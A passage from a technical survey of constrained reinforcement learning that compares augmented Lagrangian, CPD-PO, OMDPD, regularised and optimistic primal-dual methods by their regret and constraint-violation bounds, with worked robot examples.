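A second version, OptCMDP-bonus, fixes the transition probabilities at their estimates and allows for their uncertainty by enlarging the bonuses. This reduces the program to about SAH variables, or 4,000 in the example. The part of the bound that grows with √K stays the same, but the part that does not grow with K becomes much larger. If at most 5 states can follow any state-action pair, the second part rises from about 1.8 million to about 240 billion, ignoring constants.

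The larger bonuses cause this because they can push a policy's estimated cost far below zero, although true costs are never negative. A method that works backwards from the last step could replace negative estimates with zero at each step. Efroni and colleagues could not see how to express this in a linear program, and left open whether any fast algorithm can do it.

### A quadratic penalty

Lagrangian methods need no linear programs. For a fixed multiplier, dynamic programming finds the best policy quickly by computing the best action at the last step and then working backwards. The OptAug-CMDP algorithm of Müller and colleagues keeps the multiplier but replaces the linear price on cost with a quadratic penalty. This is known as the augmented Lagrangian method. Write ṽ_k(π) = C̃_k(π) − b for the estimated violation. In episode k, the algorithm chooses the policy, and transition probabilities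 within their intervals, to maximise

R̃_k(π) − ([λ_k + η_k·ṽ_k(π)]₊)² / (2η_k)

It then updates the multiplier as usual, to [λ_k + η_k·ṽ_k(π_k)]₊.

We can try this on the robot that moves fast or slowly, with known costs and the step size η = 0.05 from the earlier dual example. If the robot moves fast with probability x at each step, its reward is 4 + 4x and its violation is v = 8x − 4. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives λ + η·v = 0.5, so the robot aims for the violation that would bring the multiplier to its best value of 0.5.

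| Episode | λ before | Chance of a fast step | v_k | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | +4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | +2 | 0.5 |
| 4 and later | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The strong violation is 10 however long the run lasts, compared with 2,004 over 1,000 episodes under the dual rule. At λ = 0.5, the ordinary Lagrangian has the same value for every mix of fast and slow steps, whereas the quadratic penalty has a single best mix.

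A larger step size makes the adjustment faster. With η = 1, the robot exceeds its limit by 0.5 in the first episode and never again.

In an unknown environment, the estimates change after every episode and the best multiplier changes with them, so λ_k may never settle. Müller and colleagues prove only that it grows at most in proportion to k, the number of episodes since exploration began. They compensate with step sizes that grow like k^2.5. The update rule implies that

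ṽ_k(π_k) ≤ λ_{k+1} / η_k

so the estimated violation in episode k is at most of order k/k^2.5 = k^(−1.5), and the sum of these terms stays bounded. The shortfall in estimated reward is at most of order λ_k²/η_k, or k^(−1/2), which adds up to √K. These bounds hold for each episode separately, whereas the telescoping argument bounds only the net change over the whole run. Together with the estimation errors, they give strong regret and strong violation of order √K.

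The quadratic term has a price, because the problem in each episode is no longer an MDP. Müller and colleagues solve it with the Frank–Wolfe method. This replaces the curved objective with a linear approximation, solves the resulting MDP, moves part of the way towards the solution, and repeats. Their bound on the number of MDPs in episode k is of order

η_k·m·S²AH / ε_k

where m is the number of constraints and ε_k is the error they tolerate in the solution. For the regret bound, they let ε_k shrink in proportion to 1/η_k, so the number of MDPs grows like k⁵. By the hundredth episode of exploration, k⁵ is already 10 billion. The actual number may be far below this upper bound, but the theory does not show that the method is faster than solving linear programs. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their subroutine requires more computation than the dual algorithm of Efroni and colleagues.

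OptAug-CMDP also needs more prior knowledge than OptCMDP. The designer has to supply a strictly safe policy and either its margin γ below the limit or a lower bound on that margin. Müller and colleagues consider this realistic in many cases. For example, a race car that must stay on the track could start with a policy that drives very slowly.

The learner plays this policy for a pre-training phase before it explores. Without that phase, the algorithm could choose transition probabilities under which the safe policy appears to break the limit. The estimated problem might then have no Slater gap, and its best multiplier might have no bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the phase lasts the larger of S²AH³/γ and N·SAH⁴/γ² episodes, where N is the largest number of states that can follow a state-action pair. With the sizes used above and a margin of γ = 4, this is about 20 million episodes.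 These episodes cause no violation, but each can add up to H to the regret.

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024) also obtain strong bounds of order √K for problems with too many states to list in a table. Their algorithm takes exponential time, so the result mainly shows that such bounds are possible.

### A multiplier without memory

In 2024, Stradi and colleagues obtained √K bounds without linear programs or a quadratic penalty. Their algorithm, constrained primal-dual policy optimisation (CPD-PO), repeats four steps:

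1. It plays π_k for one episode and observes the reward and cost of each action taken.
2. It updates its estimates and computes an optimistic cost for π_k with dynamic programming.
3. It sets the multiplier to 0 if this cost is at most b, and to (H+1)/ρ if it is higher.
4. It subtracts the priced cost from the optimistic reward of each visited state-action pair, allowing each step an equal share b/H of the limit, and uses the result to update the policy.

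If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier, which takes one of the same two values, and ρ is the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy every constraint.

CPD-PO updates its policy using an algorithm by Luo and co-authors, policy optimisation with dilated bonuses. This algorithm adjusts the action probabilities separately in each state, so it doesn't have to optimise over visit frequencies. It also works even when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, which CPD-PO needs because its multiplier jumps up and down in response to the learner's own policy.

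The multiplier of CPD-PO depends only on the latest policy and the current estimates, so it does not lag behind the violations as a standard multiplier does. In the earlier problem with two actions, p is both the reward and the cost, and the limit is 1/2. Here H = 1 and ρ = 1/2, so the higher multiplier is 4.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the learner knows all costs and uses the exponential-weights update from the previous section instead of Luo and co-authors' algorithm. The log-odds y then rise by η when p is at most 1/2 and fall by 3η when p is above 1/2.

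Suppose η = 0.01 and the learner starts at p = 0.8. It takes 47 episodes to bring p down to 1/2 or below, and accumulates a strong violation of less than 8 in that time. After that, y repeats a cycle of one step down and three steps up. The learner is unsafe in one episode out of four, by at most 0.0025. Over 10,000 episodes, its strong violation is at most about 14, whereas the standard method exceeded 1,000 from the same starting point with the same step size. The new policy never settles either, but it stays within a narrow band around the limit, and the band shrinks with η.

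### How the penalty produces strong bounds

If the learner knows the costs, the multiplier rule turns the Lagrangian value of π_k into

R(π_k) − ((H+1)/ρ)·[v_k]₊

This is a penalty on the positive part of the violation. The multiplier is zero whenever the policy is safe, so a policy gets no credit for being safer than required. For the fast-or-slow robot, ρ is 4 and the higher multiplier is 21/4 = 5.25. The reckless policy then has a value of 8 − 5.25 × 4 = −13, the cautious policy 4, and the even mix 6.

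No policy can do better than the even mix here, and the same holds in general. We showed earlier that an unsafe policy gains at most λ* in reward for each unit of excess, and that λ* is at most H/ρ:

R(π_k) − R(π*) ≤ (H/ρ)·[v_k]₊

The penalty charges (H+1)/ρ per unit, which is always more than the policy can gain. Now define the gap of episode k as

g_k = R(π*) − R(π_k) + ((H+1)/ρ)·[v_k]₊

The gap has three useful properties:

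- It is never negative.
- It is at least as large as the reward shortfall, R(π*) − R(π_k).
- It is at least [v_k]₊/ρ, because 1/ρ of the penalty remains after subtracting the largest possible gain. This is why the multiplier is (H+1)/ρ and not H/ρ.

The policy-update algorithm bounds the signed sum of these gaps. Its guarantee states that, over the whole run, the Lagrangian values of the policies played fall short of those of any fixed policy by at most some total B of order √K. This holds for π* in particular. Since π* is safe, a multiplier can never push its Lagrangian value below R(π*), so Σ g_k ≤ B. But a signed sum of non-negative numbers has nothing to cancel, and therefore

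strong regret ≤ B

strong violation ≤ ρ·B

An ordinary primal-dual method has a similar bound on its Lagrangian shortfall, but individual terms in the sum can be negative. When λ is 0, for example, the best safe policy has a Lagrangian value of 6 and the reckless policy has a value of 8, so a reckless episode adds −2 to the sum and cancels the +2 from a cautious episode. With the penalty of CPD-PO, a reckless episode adds 19 and a cautious one adds 2. A learner that alternated between the two policies for 1,000 episodes would then have a total of 10,500 instead of 0. Because this total grows linearly with the number of episodes K, a bound of order √K rules out such alternation in long runs.

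In the online problem, the learner may set the multiplier to 0 for an unsafe policy because the policy's optimistic cost estimate is too low, so a gap can be negative. Stradi and colleagues prove that the gap is never below −e_k, where e_k is a non-negative error that combines uncertainty about the costs and about how often the policy visits each state-action pair. They add e_k to every gap to make all terms non-negative, then show that the sum of the e_k is of order √K. Uncertainty about rewards does not affect e_k, because the choice of multiplier does not depend on rewards.

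The full theorems hold with high probability. Stradi and colleagues count a state separately for each step at which it can occur. If X is the resulting number of states, at most about S·H, the bounds are

strong regret: Õ((m·H³·X·√(AK) + m·H⁵) / ρ)

strong violation: Õ(m·H³·X·√(AK) + m·H⁵)

The Slater gap appears only in the regret bound. A small ρ makes the penalty steep, which widens the range of values the policy update has to handle, and B grows like 1/ρ. In the violation bound, B is multiplied by ρ, which cancels this dependence.

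These theorems answer the question that Efroni and colleagues left open, since CPD-PO is a primal-dual method with the same rates in K as the linear programs. The regularised method in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, from earlier in 2024, reaches only K^0.93. However, CPD-PO drops the gradient step on the multiplier, so its strong bounds are compatible with Efroni and colleagues' view that the original Lagrangian algorithms cannot have them. It also has no last-iterate guarantee, so an operator could stop the run just after an unsafe update.

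CPD-PO requires ρ as an input. Underestimating ρ is harmless for violation, because the multiplier only gets larger and the argument above still works, but it worsens the regret bound. Overestimating ρ can be dangerous. The lobby-or-corridor robot has ρ = 0.3, which gives a multiplier of 70. If its designer assumed ρ = 5, the multiplier would be only 4.2. The lobby would then have a penalised value of 8 − 4.2 × 0.3 = 6.74, compared with 6.5 for the best safe policy, so the algorithm would favour the lobby and exceed the limit by 0.3 in run after run. An online learner cannot compute ρ in advance, because finding the safest policy takes exploration.

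### Costs that change between episodes

The algorithms described so far assume that the costs follow the same distribution throughout, so the learner can estimate them by averaging. Averaging is of little use if the costs change arbitrarily between episodes. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) let an adversary choose the costs of each episode in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*. Transition probabilities stay fixed, and rewards still come from one distribution.

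The learner is compared with the best policy that is safe in every episode, the same strict benchmark as in adversarial online convex optimisation. It also gets more information, because after each episode it sees the costs of all state-action pairs, including those it did not visit. A delivery robot would need something like cameras in every corridor to get this information.

Their algorithm, OMDPD (optimistic mirror descent primal-dual), does not assume a Slater gap. An adversary could make the gap as small as it liked, so a bound that contains 1/ρ would be worthless. The multiplier adds up only the positive parts of the violations:

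λ_k = λ_{k−1} + α·[v_k]₊

where α is a constant. As explained earlier, the Slater argument cannot keep such a multiplier small. OMDPD gets around this by letting the penalty grow exponentially. The weight on a violation is β·exp(βλ), where β is a small constant, and the learner minimises a loss that combines this penalty with the negative reward. Sinha and Vaze used a similar construction for online convex optimisation.

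Without the constants, the central inequality of the proof is

(exp(βλ_K) − 1) + regret ≤ √K + √K·β·exp(βλ_K)

The left side measures how far the penalty has grown, plus the regret under the learner's estimates. The right side is the usual √K error of the optimisation method, which gets worse as the weight on violations increases. With β = 1/(2√K), half of the exponential on the left remains after cancelling, so

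regret + ½·exp(βλ_K) ≤ √K + 1

The exponential is positive, so the regret is at most about √K. No episode can earn more than H above the benchmark, so the regret is at least −H·K. The exponential is therefore at most of order H·K, and taking logarithms bounds λ_K by order √K·log K. Since λ_K is α times the accumulated violation, this bounds the strong violation. Estimating the transition probabilities adds an error of order √K to both bounds.

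Zhu and colleagues prove the same rates for random costs from a fixed distribution, again without a Slater gap. Their table of earlier work lists the violation bound of Efroni and colleagues as weak, which is correct for that paper's Lagrangian algorithms but not for its linear-programming ones.

OMDPD's theorem bounds strong violation but only signed regret. This matters little for fixed cost distributions, because the inequality from the section on measures converts these two bounds into a bound on strong regret. The conversion fails against an adversary. Suppose the lobby is crowded in even episodes and empty in odd ones. The benchmark policy has to be safe in every episode, so it uses the lobby sparingly even when it is empty. A learner that goes through the empty lobby earns more than the benchmark without breaking any limit, and these gains can offset poor performance in other episodes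 when the signed regret is summed.

OMDPD also solves two convex optimisation problems over visit frequencies in every episode, a kind of computation that CPD-PO avoids. The simulation evidence is limited. Zhu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem with five states and three actions, and over 3,000 episodes the violation grew more slowly than the number of episodes. In the adversarial version, however, they drew each episode's costs at random from seven values, so no adversary tried to exploit the learner's behaviour.

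### What the lower bound covers

Stradi et al. and Zhu et al. both call √K optimal for regret and violation. The lower bound that Stradi et al. mention is for regret in unconstrained MDPs, where no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √K. It also applies to constrained problems, because an unconstrained MDP is a constrained one in which every cost is zero. It holds for both signed and strong regret, because no policy can beat the optimal one when there are no constraints to violate. But violation is always zero in such a problem, so the bound places no lower limit on violation.

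There cannot be a lower bound on violation alone, because a robot can stay forever in a corridor known to be safe and have no violation, although its regret grows in proportion to K. A learner that must also keep regret low faces a trade-off, as in the following example. Action A has reward 1 and an uncertain cost, action B has reward and cost 0, and the cost limit is 1/4. In the first version, A incurs a cost of 1 with probability 1/2, so the learner should choose A half the time. In the second version, the probability is 1/2 + ε, so the learner should choose A about 1/2 − ε of the time.

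If ε is a small multiple of 1/√K, then K episodes are too few to tell the two versions apart reliably. A learner that chooses A half the time exceeds the limit by ε/2 per episode in the second version. A learner that chooses A with probability 1/2 − ε loses ε of reward per episode in the first. Over K episodes, either total is of order √K, and choosing a probability in between only divides it between regret and violation. So no learner can keep both below order √K in every problem. But a learner may be able to reduce its violation further by aiming slightly below the limit, while its regret stays at order √K.

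"Optimal" also describes only how the bounds grow with K, and their other factors differ enormously. With one constraint, no learner's strong violation can exceed H·K, since each episode costs at most H. Suppose such a problem has 50 states that can each occur at all 20 steps, 4 actions, and at most 5 possible next states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for OptAug-CMDP, √(N·SAH⁴K) + S²AH³, falls below H·K after about 5.5 million episodes, and the bound for CPD-PO after about 640 billion. Both algorithms may perform far better in practice, but in shorter runs the theorems do not rule out the highest possible cost in every episode.

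## Damping the oscillation by regularisation

The standard primal-dual method circles the optimum because nothing in its updates damps the oscillation. Regularisation damps it by adding small terms to the Lagrangian, which gradually reduce the influence of past updates on both the policy and the multiplier. The modified Lagrangian has a different optimum, so the method settles slightly away from the original one.

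### The new updates

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, analysed a method of this kind for a known environment. Written with a cost limit, their regularised Lagrangian is

L_τ(π, λ) = R(π) − λ·v(π) + τ·(Ent(π) + λ²/2)

Ent(π) is the entropy of the policy, the expected sum of ln(1/π(a|s)) over the steps of an episode. For a single choice between two actions, the entropy is 0 if the learner always picks the same one and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it flips a fair coin. The learner chooses the policy to maximise L_τ and the multiplier to minimise it, so the extra terms favour random policies and small multipliers.

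The entropy term breaks ties between policies. In the two-armed problem, where p is both the reward and the cost and the cost limit is 1/2, every policy has the same ordinary Lagrangian value at λ = 1. With the entropy term, p = 1/2 is the only optimal policy at λ = 1.

The updates become

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s)·exp(η·Q_k(s, a))

λ_{k+1} = (1 − ητ)·λ_k + η·v_k, kept between 0 and λ_max

The policy formula has the same form as before, but Q_k now includes a bonus of τ·ln(1/π_k(a|s)) at every step, which is large for actions that the policy rarely takes. The multiplier loses a fraction ητ of its value in every episode. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, the effect of a violation on the multiplier halves after about 1,400 episodes. With a standard multiplier, the effect lasts until later episodes offset it by satisfying the constraint with room to spare.

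### The cycle becomes a spiral

In the two-armed problem, with y again the log-odds of choosing A, the updates are

y_{k+1} = (1 − ητ)·y_k + η(1 − λ_k)

λ_{k+1} = (1 − ητ)·λ_k + η(p_k − 1/2)

The table shows a learner with τ = 0.05 that starts where the undamped one did, at p = 0.8 and λ = 1. One unit of time is again 1/η episodes.

| Time | p | λ | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
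| 3.7 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 0 |
| 6.3 | 0.35 | 1.03 | −0.15 |
| 9.1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 12.7 | 0.69 | 0.96 | +0.19 |
| Eventually | 0.55 | 0.99 | +0.05 |

Without regularisation, p would have swung down to 0.2 and back up to 0.8. With it, each swing is about half the size of the one a full cycle earlier, and the learner spirals towards a resting point.

That resting point is unsafe. At rest, the multiplier no longer changes, so λ = (1 − ητ)·λ + η·v, which gives

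v = τ·λ

The multiplier shrinks in every episode, and only a continuing violation can replace what it loses. With τ = 0.05 and λ close to 1, the violation is about 0.05. The same equation holds for any regularised problem whose multiplier settles strictly between 0 and λ_max, so the bias is always towards violation. A designer could offset this bias by tightening the limit, which is one use of a safety margin.

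A larger τ stops the oscillation sooner but increases the bias. The next table shows this for η = 0.01. Its last column uses a linear approximation near the resting point.

| τ | Violation at rest | Episodes until the swings halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 350 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 7,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | Never, they slowly grow |

The last row differs because finite steps push the learner outwards, as in the standard method. Near the optimum, this drift enlarges the swings by a fraction of about η²/8 per episode, while regularisation shrinks them by a fraction ητ. The learner therefore spirals inwards only if τ is larger than η/8.

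Over 10,000 episodes with η = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, regularisation lowers the strong violation from a little over 1,000 to roughly 570. But it raises the signed violation from at most 76 to about 500, because there is little slack below the limit to offset the excess. After about 3,300 episodes, every regularised policy exceeds the limit slightly, whereas the undamped learner exceeds it by much more in half of its episodes.

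With a fixed τ, the strong violation still grows in proportion to K, by about τ per episode. It becomes sublinear only if τ is smaller in longer runs. The oscillation takes on the order of 1/(ητ) episodes to settle and the bias adds τ·K, so setting η = τ gives a total of order 1/τ² + τ·K. The best choice is τ = K^(−1/3), which makes the strong violation of order K^(2/3). This calculation assumes known costs and a single constraint, and the general proofs give weaker rates.

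### A potential that shrinks

The 2024 proof by Müller and colleagues covers unknown environments. It measures how far the learner is from the resting point (π_τ, λ_τ) with a potential:

Φ_k = D(π_τ, π_k) + (λ_τ − λ_k)²/2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only if they are equal. Here it compares the action probabilities of the two policies in each state and adds up the results, weighting each state by how often π_τ visits it.

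The two-armed problem shows why Φ shrinks. Write p_τ and y_τ for the resting values of p and y. In the continuous approximation, Φ changes over time at the rate

−τ·[(p − p_τ)(y − y_τ) + (λ − λ_τ)²]

The derivation also produces two terms of the form (p − p_τ)(λ − λ_τ) with opposite signs, which cancel. The product (p − p_τ)(y − y_τ) is at least as large as D, so Φ falls at least as fast as e^(−τt). When τ = 0, Φ stays constant and equals the conserved quantity E from the undamped cycle minus the minimum of E.

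The general proof has the same structure. It bounds the progress of the policy update towards π_τ and the progress of the multiplier update towards λ_τ, then adds the two bounds. The sum contains the difference

L_τ(π_τ, λ_k) − L_τ(π_k, λ_τ)

This difference is never negative, because π_τ is the best response to λ_τ and λ_τ is the best response to π_τ. The proof can therefore drop it, which leaves

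Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)·Φ_k + η²·G + η·e_k

G accounts for the finite step size, and e_k for the learner's estimation errors in episode k. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives three terms:

Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)^k·Φ_1 + (η/τ)·G + η·Σ e_j

The initial distance fades, the finite steps leave an error of order η/τ, and the estimation errors add up to order λ_max·√k. The last term is pessimistic because it includes every past error at full size, although the factor 1 − ητ shrinks older errors.

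### From the potential to K^0.93

A small Φ_k means that π_k is close to π_τ, but the goal is a bound on the violation. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of their divergence, provides one part of it. The rest is the bias of π_τ itself. Leaving out a smaller term, Müller and colleagues obtain

[v_k]₊ ≤ H^(3/2)·√(2Φ_k) + τ·λ_max + H²/(ρ·λ_max)

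The bias terms come from comparing λ_τ with the multiplier λ_max, at which a violation of size v incurs a penalty of λ_max·v. The proof shows that this penalty cannot exceed the reward that π_τ could gain by violating constraints (at most H²/ρ) plus a regularisation term of order τ·λ_max². Dividing by λ_max gives the two bias terms, H²/(ρ·λ_max) and a term of order τ·λ_max. Widening the multiplier's range by raising λ_max therefore makes the first term smaller and the second larger.

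Unlike earlier proofs for the regularised method, this argument works for any number of constraints, but the bound it gives can be very loose. In the two-armed problem with τ = 0.05, the two bias terms add up to 0.63 even with the best choice of λ_max, which is about 6.3. The actual bias is 0.05, and no policy in that problem can exceed the limit by more than 0.5.

To see where the exponent comes from, suppose we want the error per episode to be of order K^(−x), ignoring all factors except powers of K.

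- Both bias terms are of order K^(−x) if λ_max = K^x and τ = K^(−2x).
- The estimation part of √Φ_k is of order √(η·λ_max·√K), which equals K^(−x) if η = K^(−3x−1/2).
- The square root of the initial potential can be as large as λ_max = K^x and takes about 1/(ητ) = K^(5x+1/2) episodes to fade, so it adds K^(6x+1/2) to the total.

The errors of order K^(−x) add up to order K^(1−x) over the run. This matches the initial contribution, K^(6x+1/2), when x = 1/14. The strong regret and strong violation are then both of order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. The corresponding parameters are τ = K^(−1/7), η of order K^(−5/7) and λ_max of order K^(1/14).

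Such a bound is useful only for extremely long runs. With all constants set to 1, it implies that at most 10·K^(13/14) of the K episodes are unsafe by 0.1 or more, and this limit is below K only when there are more than 10^14 episodes. With a bound of √K, the corresponding limit would be below K for any run of more than 100 episodes.

The constants are much larger than 1. For 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, one constraint and a Slater gap of 4, the bound falls below H·K, the highest possible total, only after about 10^47 episodes, ignoring logarithms. Methods with strong bounds of order √K, such as CPD-PO, are much better in this respect.

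### Regularisation that fades during the run

Kitamura and colleagues reduce τ and η from episode to episode instead of fixing them in advance:

τ_k = k^(−1/7) and η_k = k^(−11/14)

The algorithm uses k + 3 in place of k. The regularisation is strong at first, when the oscillations are large, and the resting point moves towards the true optimum as τ_k falls. But τ_k must not fall too quickly. The influence of earlier policies and multipliers decays at a rate of η_k·τ_k per episode, and these rates must add up to infinity over an endless run, or part of the initial error would remain. The two exponents must therefore sum to at most 1. The theorem assumes a sum below 1, and here it is 13/14.

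Kitamura and colleagues also replace the typical confidence bonus, which contains ln K, with a smaller one that shrinks like √(ln ln N/N) after N visits to a state-action pair. They argue that the method of Müller and colleagues cannot have a Uniform-PAC guarantee because it uses the typical bonus.

These changes give the Uniform-PAC bound of order 1/ε⁷ and the strong violation of order K^(6/7) mentioned earlier. The exponent 7 comes from another trade-off. If τ_k = k^(−a) and η_k = k^(−c), the bound contains (1/ε)^(1/a) from the bias and (1/ε)^(2/(c − 1/2)) from estimation and step errors. Lowering both powers to 6 would require a = 1/6 and c = 5/6, which sum to exactly 1.

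With constants set to 1, the bound allows 10^7 episodes with an error above 0.1, so it is informative only for runs longer than that. This leaves out the factor H^25, which is about 3 × 10^32 for episodes of 20 steps. The theorem also includes a term that depends only on a and c and grows rapidly as their sum approaches 1. When the sum is 13/14, this term is about 2 × 10^45 episodes. Kitamura and colleagues don't know whether the gap between K^(6/7) and √K comes from their analysis or is a real limitation of primal-dual methods with Uniform-PAC guarantees.

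Kitamura and colleagues tested what each change contributes on a random problem with 30 states, 3 actions and 10 steps. The full algorithm converged to an optimal policy. It oscillated without regularisation, settled on a biased policy when τ and η were fixed, and learned slowly with the typical bonus. Their published curves come from a single run, but they say that other random seeds gave similar results.

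### What the simulation shows

Müller and colleagues tested their method on a random problem with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. They drew each utility as one minus the reward, plus a little noise, because with independently drawn rewards and constraints a policy could satisfy the constraint too easily for oscillations to occur. In terms of costs, each action's cost is about equal to its reward, as in the two-armed problem.

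Each method ran for 4,000 episodes, and the results are averages over five runs. The standard primal-dual method's policies kept oscillating around the limit, while the regularised method's policies settled. The regularised method had lower strong regret and strong violation, but the standard method did better on both signed measures, as expected from the two-armed calculation. A larger step size made the standard method oscillate faster but did not change the size of the swings.

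Müller and colleagues infer that the standard method's strong violation will grow linearly, because the oscillations of its individual policies show no sign of fading. Over the 4,000 episodes shown, however, the growth could look sublinear. A regularised version of the dual algorithm, for which they prove no guarantees, behaved much like the regularised primal-dual method.

The experiment supports the idea of regularisation but does not test the theorem, because Müller and colleagues chose the parameters empirically. They tried six settings for each method and reported the one with the best strong regret in hindsight. For the regularised method, the settings combined step sizes η of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with τ = 0.01 and 0.02. For K = 4,000, the theorem prescribes τ ≈ 0.31 and a step size of at most about 0.0005. At those values, the factor (1 − ητ)^k would reduce the initial potential by no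 more than half in 4,000 episodes, and the bias would be 15 to 30 times larger than in the experiment for the same multiplier. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical values need many episodes to show a benefit and call them overly pessimistic.

The chosen values also introduce bias. Since costs nearly equal rewards, the best multiplier should be close to 1. The resting violation would then be 0.01 to 0.02 per episode, which adds up to 40 to 80 over the whole run and would keep growing linearly if the run continued with the same τ.

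### Optimistic gradients

Friction is not the only way to stop the cycle. An optimistic gradient method assumes that the latest change in the gradient will continue and acts on it one step early. (The word has nothing to do with optimistic estimates of reward and cost.) In the two-armed problem, the updates are

y_{k+1} = y_k + η·[(1 − λ_k) − (λ_k − λ_{k−1})]

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η·[(p_k − 1/2) + (p_k − p_{k−1})]

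While the multiplier is rising, the policy behaves as if the multiplier were already higher. The multiplier rises by about η times the violation, so the effect on the policy is much like that of the proportional term of a PID multiplier, with a weight of η.

Close to the optimum, the look-ahead shrinks the swings by a fraction of about η²/8 per episode, while the standard method's simultaneous steps enlarge them by the same fraction. It adds no bias, because the updates stop only at the true optimum. With η = 0.1, the swings halve in about 550 episodes. But because the damping depends on the square of the step size, the usual online choice of η = 1/√K reduces the swings by only about 12% over the entire run, so half of the episodes would still be unsafe by a substantial amount.

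Two groups applied optimistic gradients to constrained MDPs in 2023, and one of them, Moskovitz and co-authors, called its method ReLOAD. Müller and colleagues describe ReLOAD's experiments as successful but point out that the convergence proof covers a different algorithm from the practical one. The algorithm in the proof works with visit frequencies, and each update takes at least as much computation as solving the whole constrained problem with a linear program. The proof also gives no convergence rate.

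Ding and colleagues proved that, for a method that updates the policy directly, the distance to the set of optimal solutions shrinks by a constant factor with each update. The number of updates needed for an error of ε therefore grows only like a power of log(1/ε). The proof requires all optimal policies to visit any given state equally often, and every state to be a possible starting state. The constant factor depends on the problem and may be very close to 1. Lu and colleagues list the result as depending on constants that could be unbounded.

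Ding and colleagues tested four methods with the same step size of 0.1. The optimistic method hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward. The regularised method, with τ = 0.08, oscillated at first and then settled at a slightly lower reward. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating and ended with an unsafe policy, while a PID multiplier avoided oscillation but earned a much lower reward. Ding and colleagues report that the final regularised policy met the constraint. Since v = τλ, this is possible only if the multiplier had fallen to zero or the violation was too small to notice.

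### Known environments: counting updates

In a known environment, the learner can compute the value of any policy exactly, so the measure of a method's efficiency is the number of policy updates it needs. The table shows how many updates regularised methods need to produce a final policy with an error of at most ε. The last column omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | Constraints | Updates | At ε = 0.1 |
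|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | One | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| Müller and colleagues | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion |
| Lu and colleagues, any start | Several | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate start | Several | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 |

The Müller and colleagues result applies to episodes of fixed length, while the others concern endless runs in which later steps count for less.

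Lu and colleagues obtained their rates in October 2026 by starting from a dual method. With regularisation, the best policy for each multiplier changes gradually as the multiplier moves. In the two-armed problem, the log-odds of p are (1 − λ)/τ. With τ = 0.05, p falls smoothly from 0.88 at λ = 0.9 to 0.12 at λ = 1.1, whereas under the unregularised dual rule it would jump from 1 to 0 at λ = 1. Because the response is smooth, the multiplier approaches its resting value without overshooting as long as its steps are small compared with τ.

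The drawback is that each multiplier step requires an accurate solution of a whole regularised MDP. Lu and colleagues replace this inner computation with a fixed number J of policy updates and track how far the policy lags behind the best response to the current multiplier. If the very first inner problem is solved accurately, the total number of updates is of order

1/ε^(2 + 3/2^J)

With J = 1, the method is an ordinary primal-dual method with an exponent of 3.5. The exponent falls to 2.75 for J = 2 and 2.375 for J = 3, and approaches the full dual method's exponent of 2 as J grows. Without an accurate start, the proven exponent for J = 1 is 5.

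They call 3.5 the fastest last-iterate rate for a primal-dual method without a coverage assumption. Many earlier proofs rely on this assumption, which is that an episode can begin in any state. It would not hold for a delivery robot that always starts from its charging station.

### Unknown environments: counting episodes

In an unknown environment, the learner has to act to get data, so the cost of a method is the number of real episodes.

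| Method | Bound | At ε = 0.1 | What the bound counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁴ | 10^14 | Episodes before the final policy has an error of at most ε |
| Kitamura and colleagues | 1/ε⁷ | 10^7 | Episodes with an error above ε in an endless run |
| Tran and colleagues | 1/ε⁶ | 10^6 | Episodes before the final policy has an error of at most ε |

The exponent 14 corresponds to the error of order K^(−1/14) derived above. Tran and colleagues reduced it to 6 in September 2026 with a sharper analysis of the same kind of regularised method. With the new exponent, halving the target error multiplies the required number of episodes by 64 instead of about 16,000. Their result does not improve the K^0.93 bound on strong violation.

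Tran and colleagues also extend the method to problems with too many states to list in a table. Under the exponential-weights update, the policy depends on the estimates of Q from all earlier updates, and storing them takes more memory as the run gets longer. Their algorithm instead fits a log-linear policy with a fixed number of weights after each update.

The fitted weights only need to capture how Q differs between actions in the same state, because adding the same number to the value of every action in a state leaves the action probabilities unchanged. For instance, if every action has a low value in one part of a building, a robot's policy doesn't need to represent this, only which action is better. The convergence proof treats the remaining fitting error separately from the estimation error, so it applies to any estimation method that is accurate enough. In a synthetic test problem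 of this type, the regularised method was stable, while the unregularised one had larger oscillations.

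## Safety margins that shrink over time

At its resting point, the regularised method slightly exceeds the limit, and estimation errors can add to the excess. A designer can allow for both by making the learner aim below the limit. With a safety margin ε_k in episode k, the learner's problem becomes

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ b − ε_k

Without a subscript, ε still denotes a tolerance or a target error.

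A margin costs reward. Suppose the learner plays the safest policy, π°, with probability ε_k/ρ and the best safe policy, π*, otherwise. Since the cost of π° is ρ below the limit, this mixture meets the tightened limit. It earns less than π* by at most

(ε_k/ρ)·(R(π*) − R(π°)) ≤ H·ε_k/ρ

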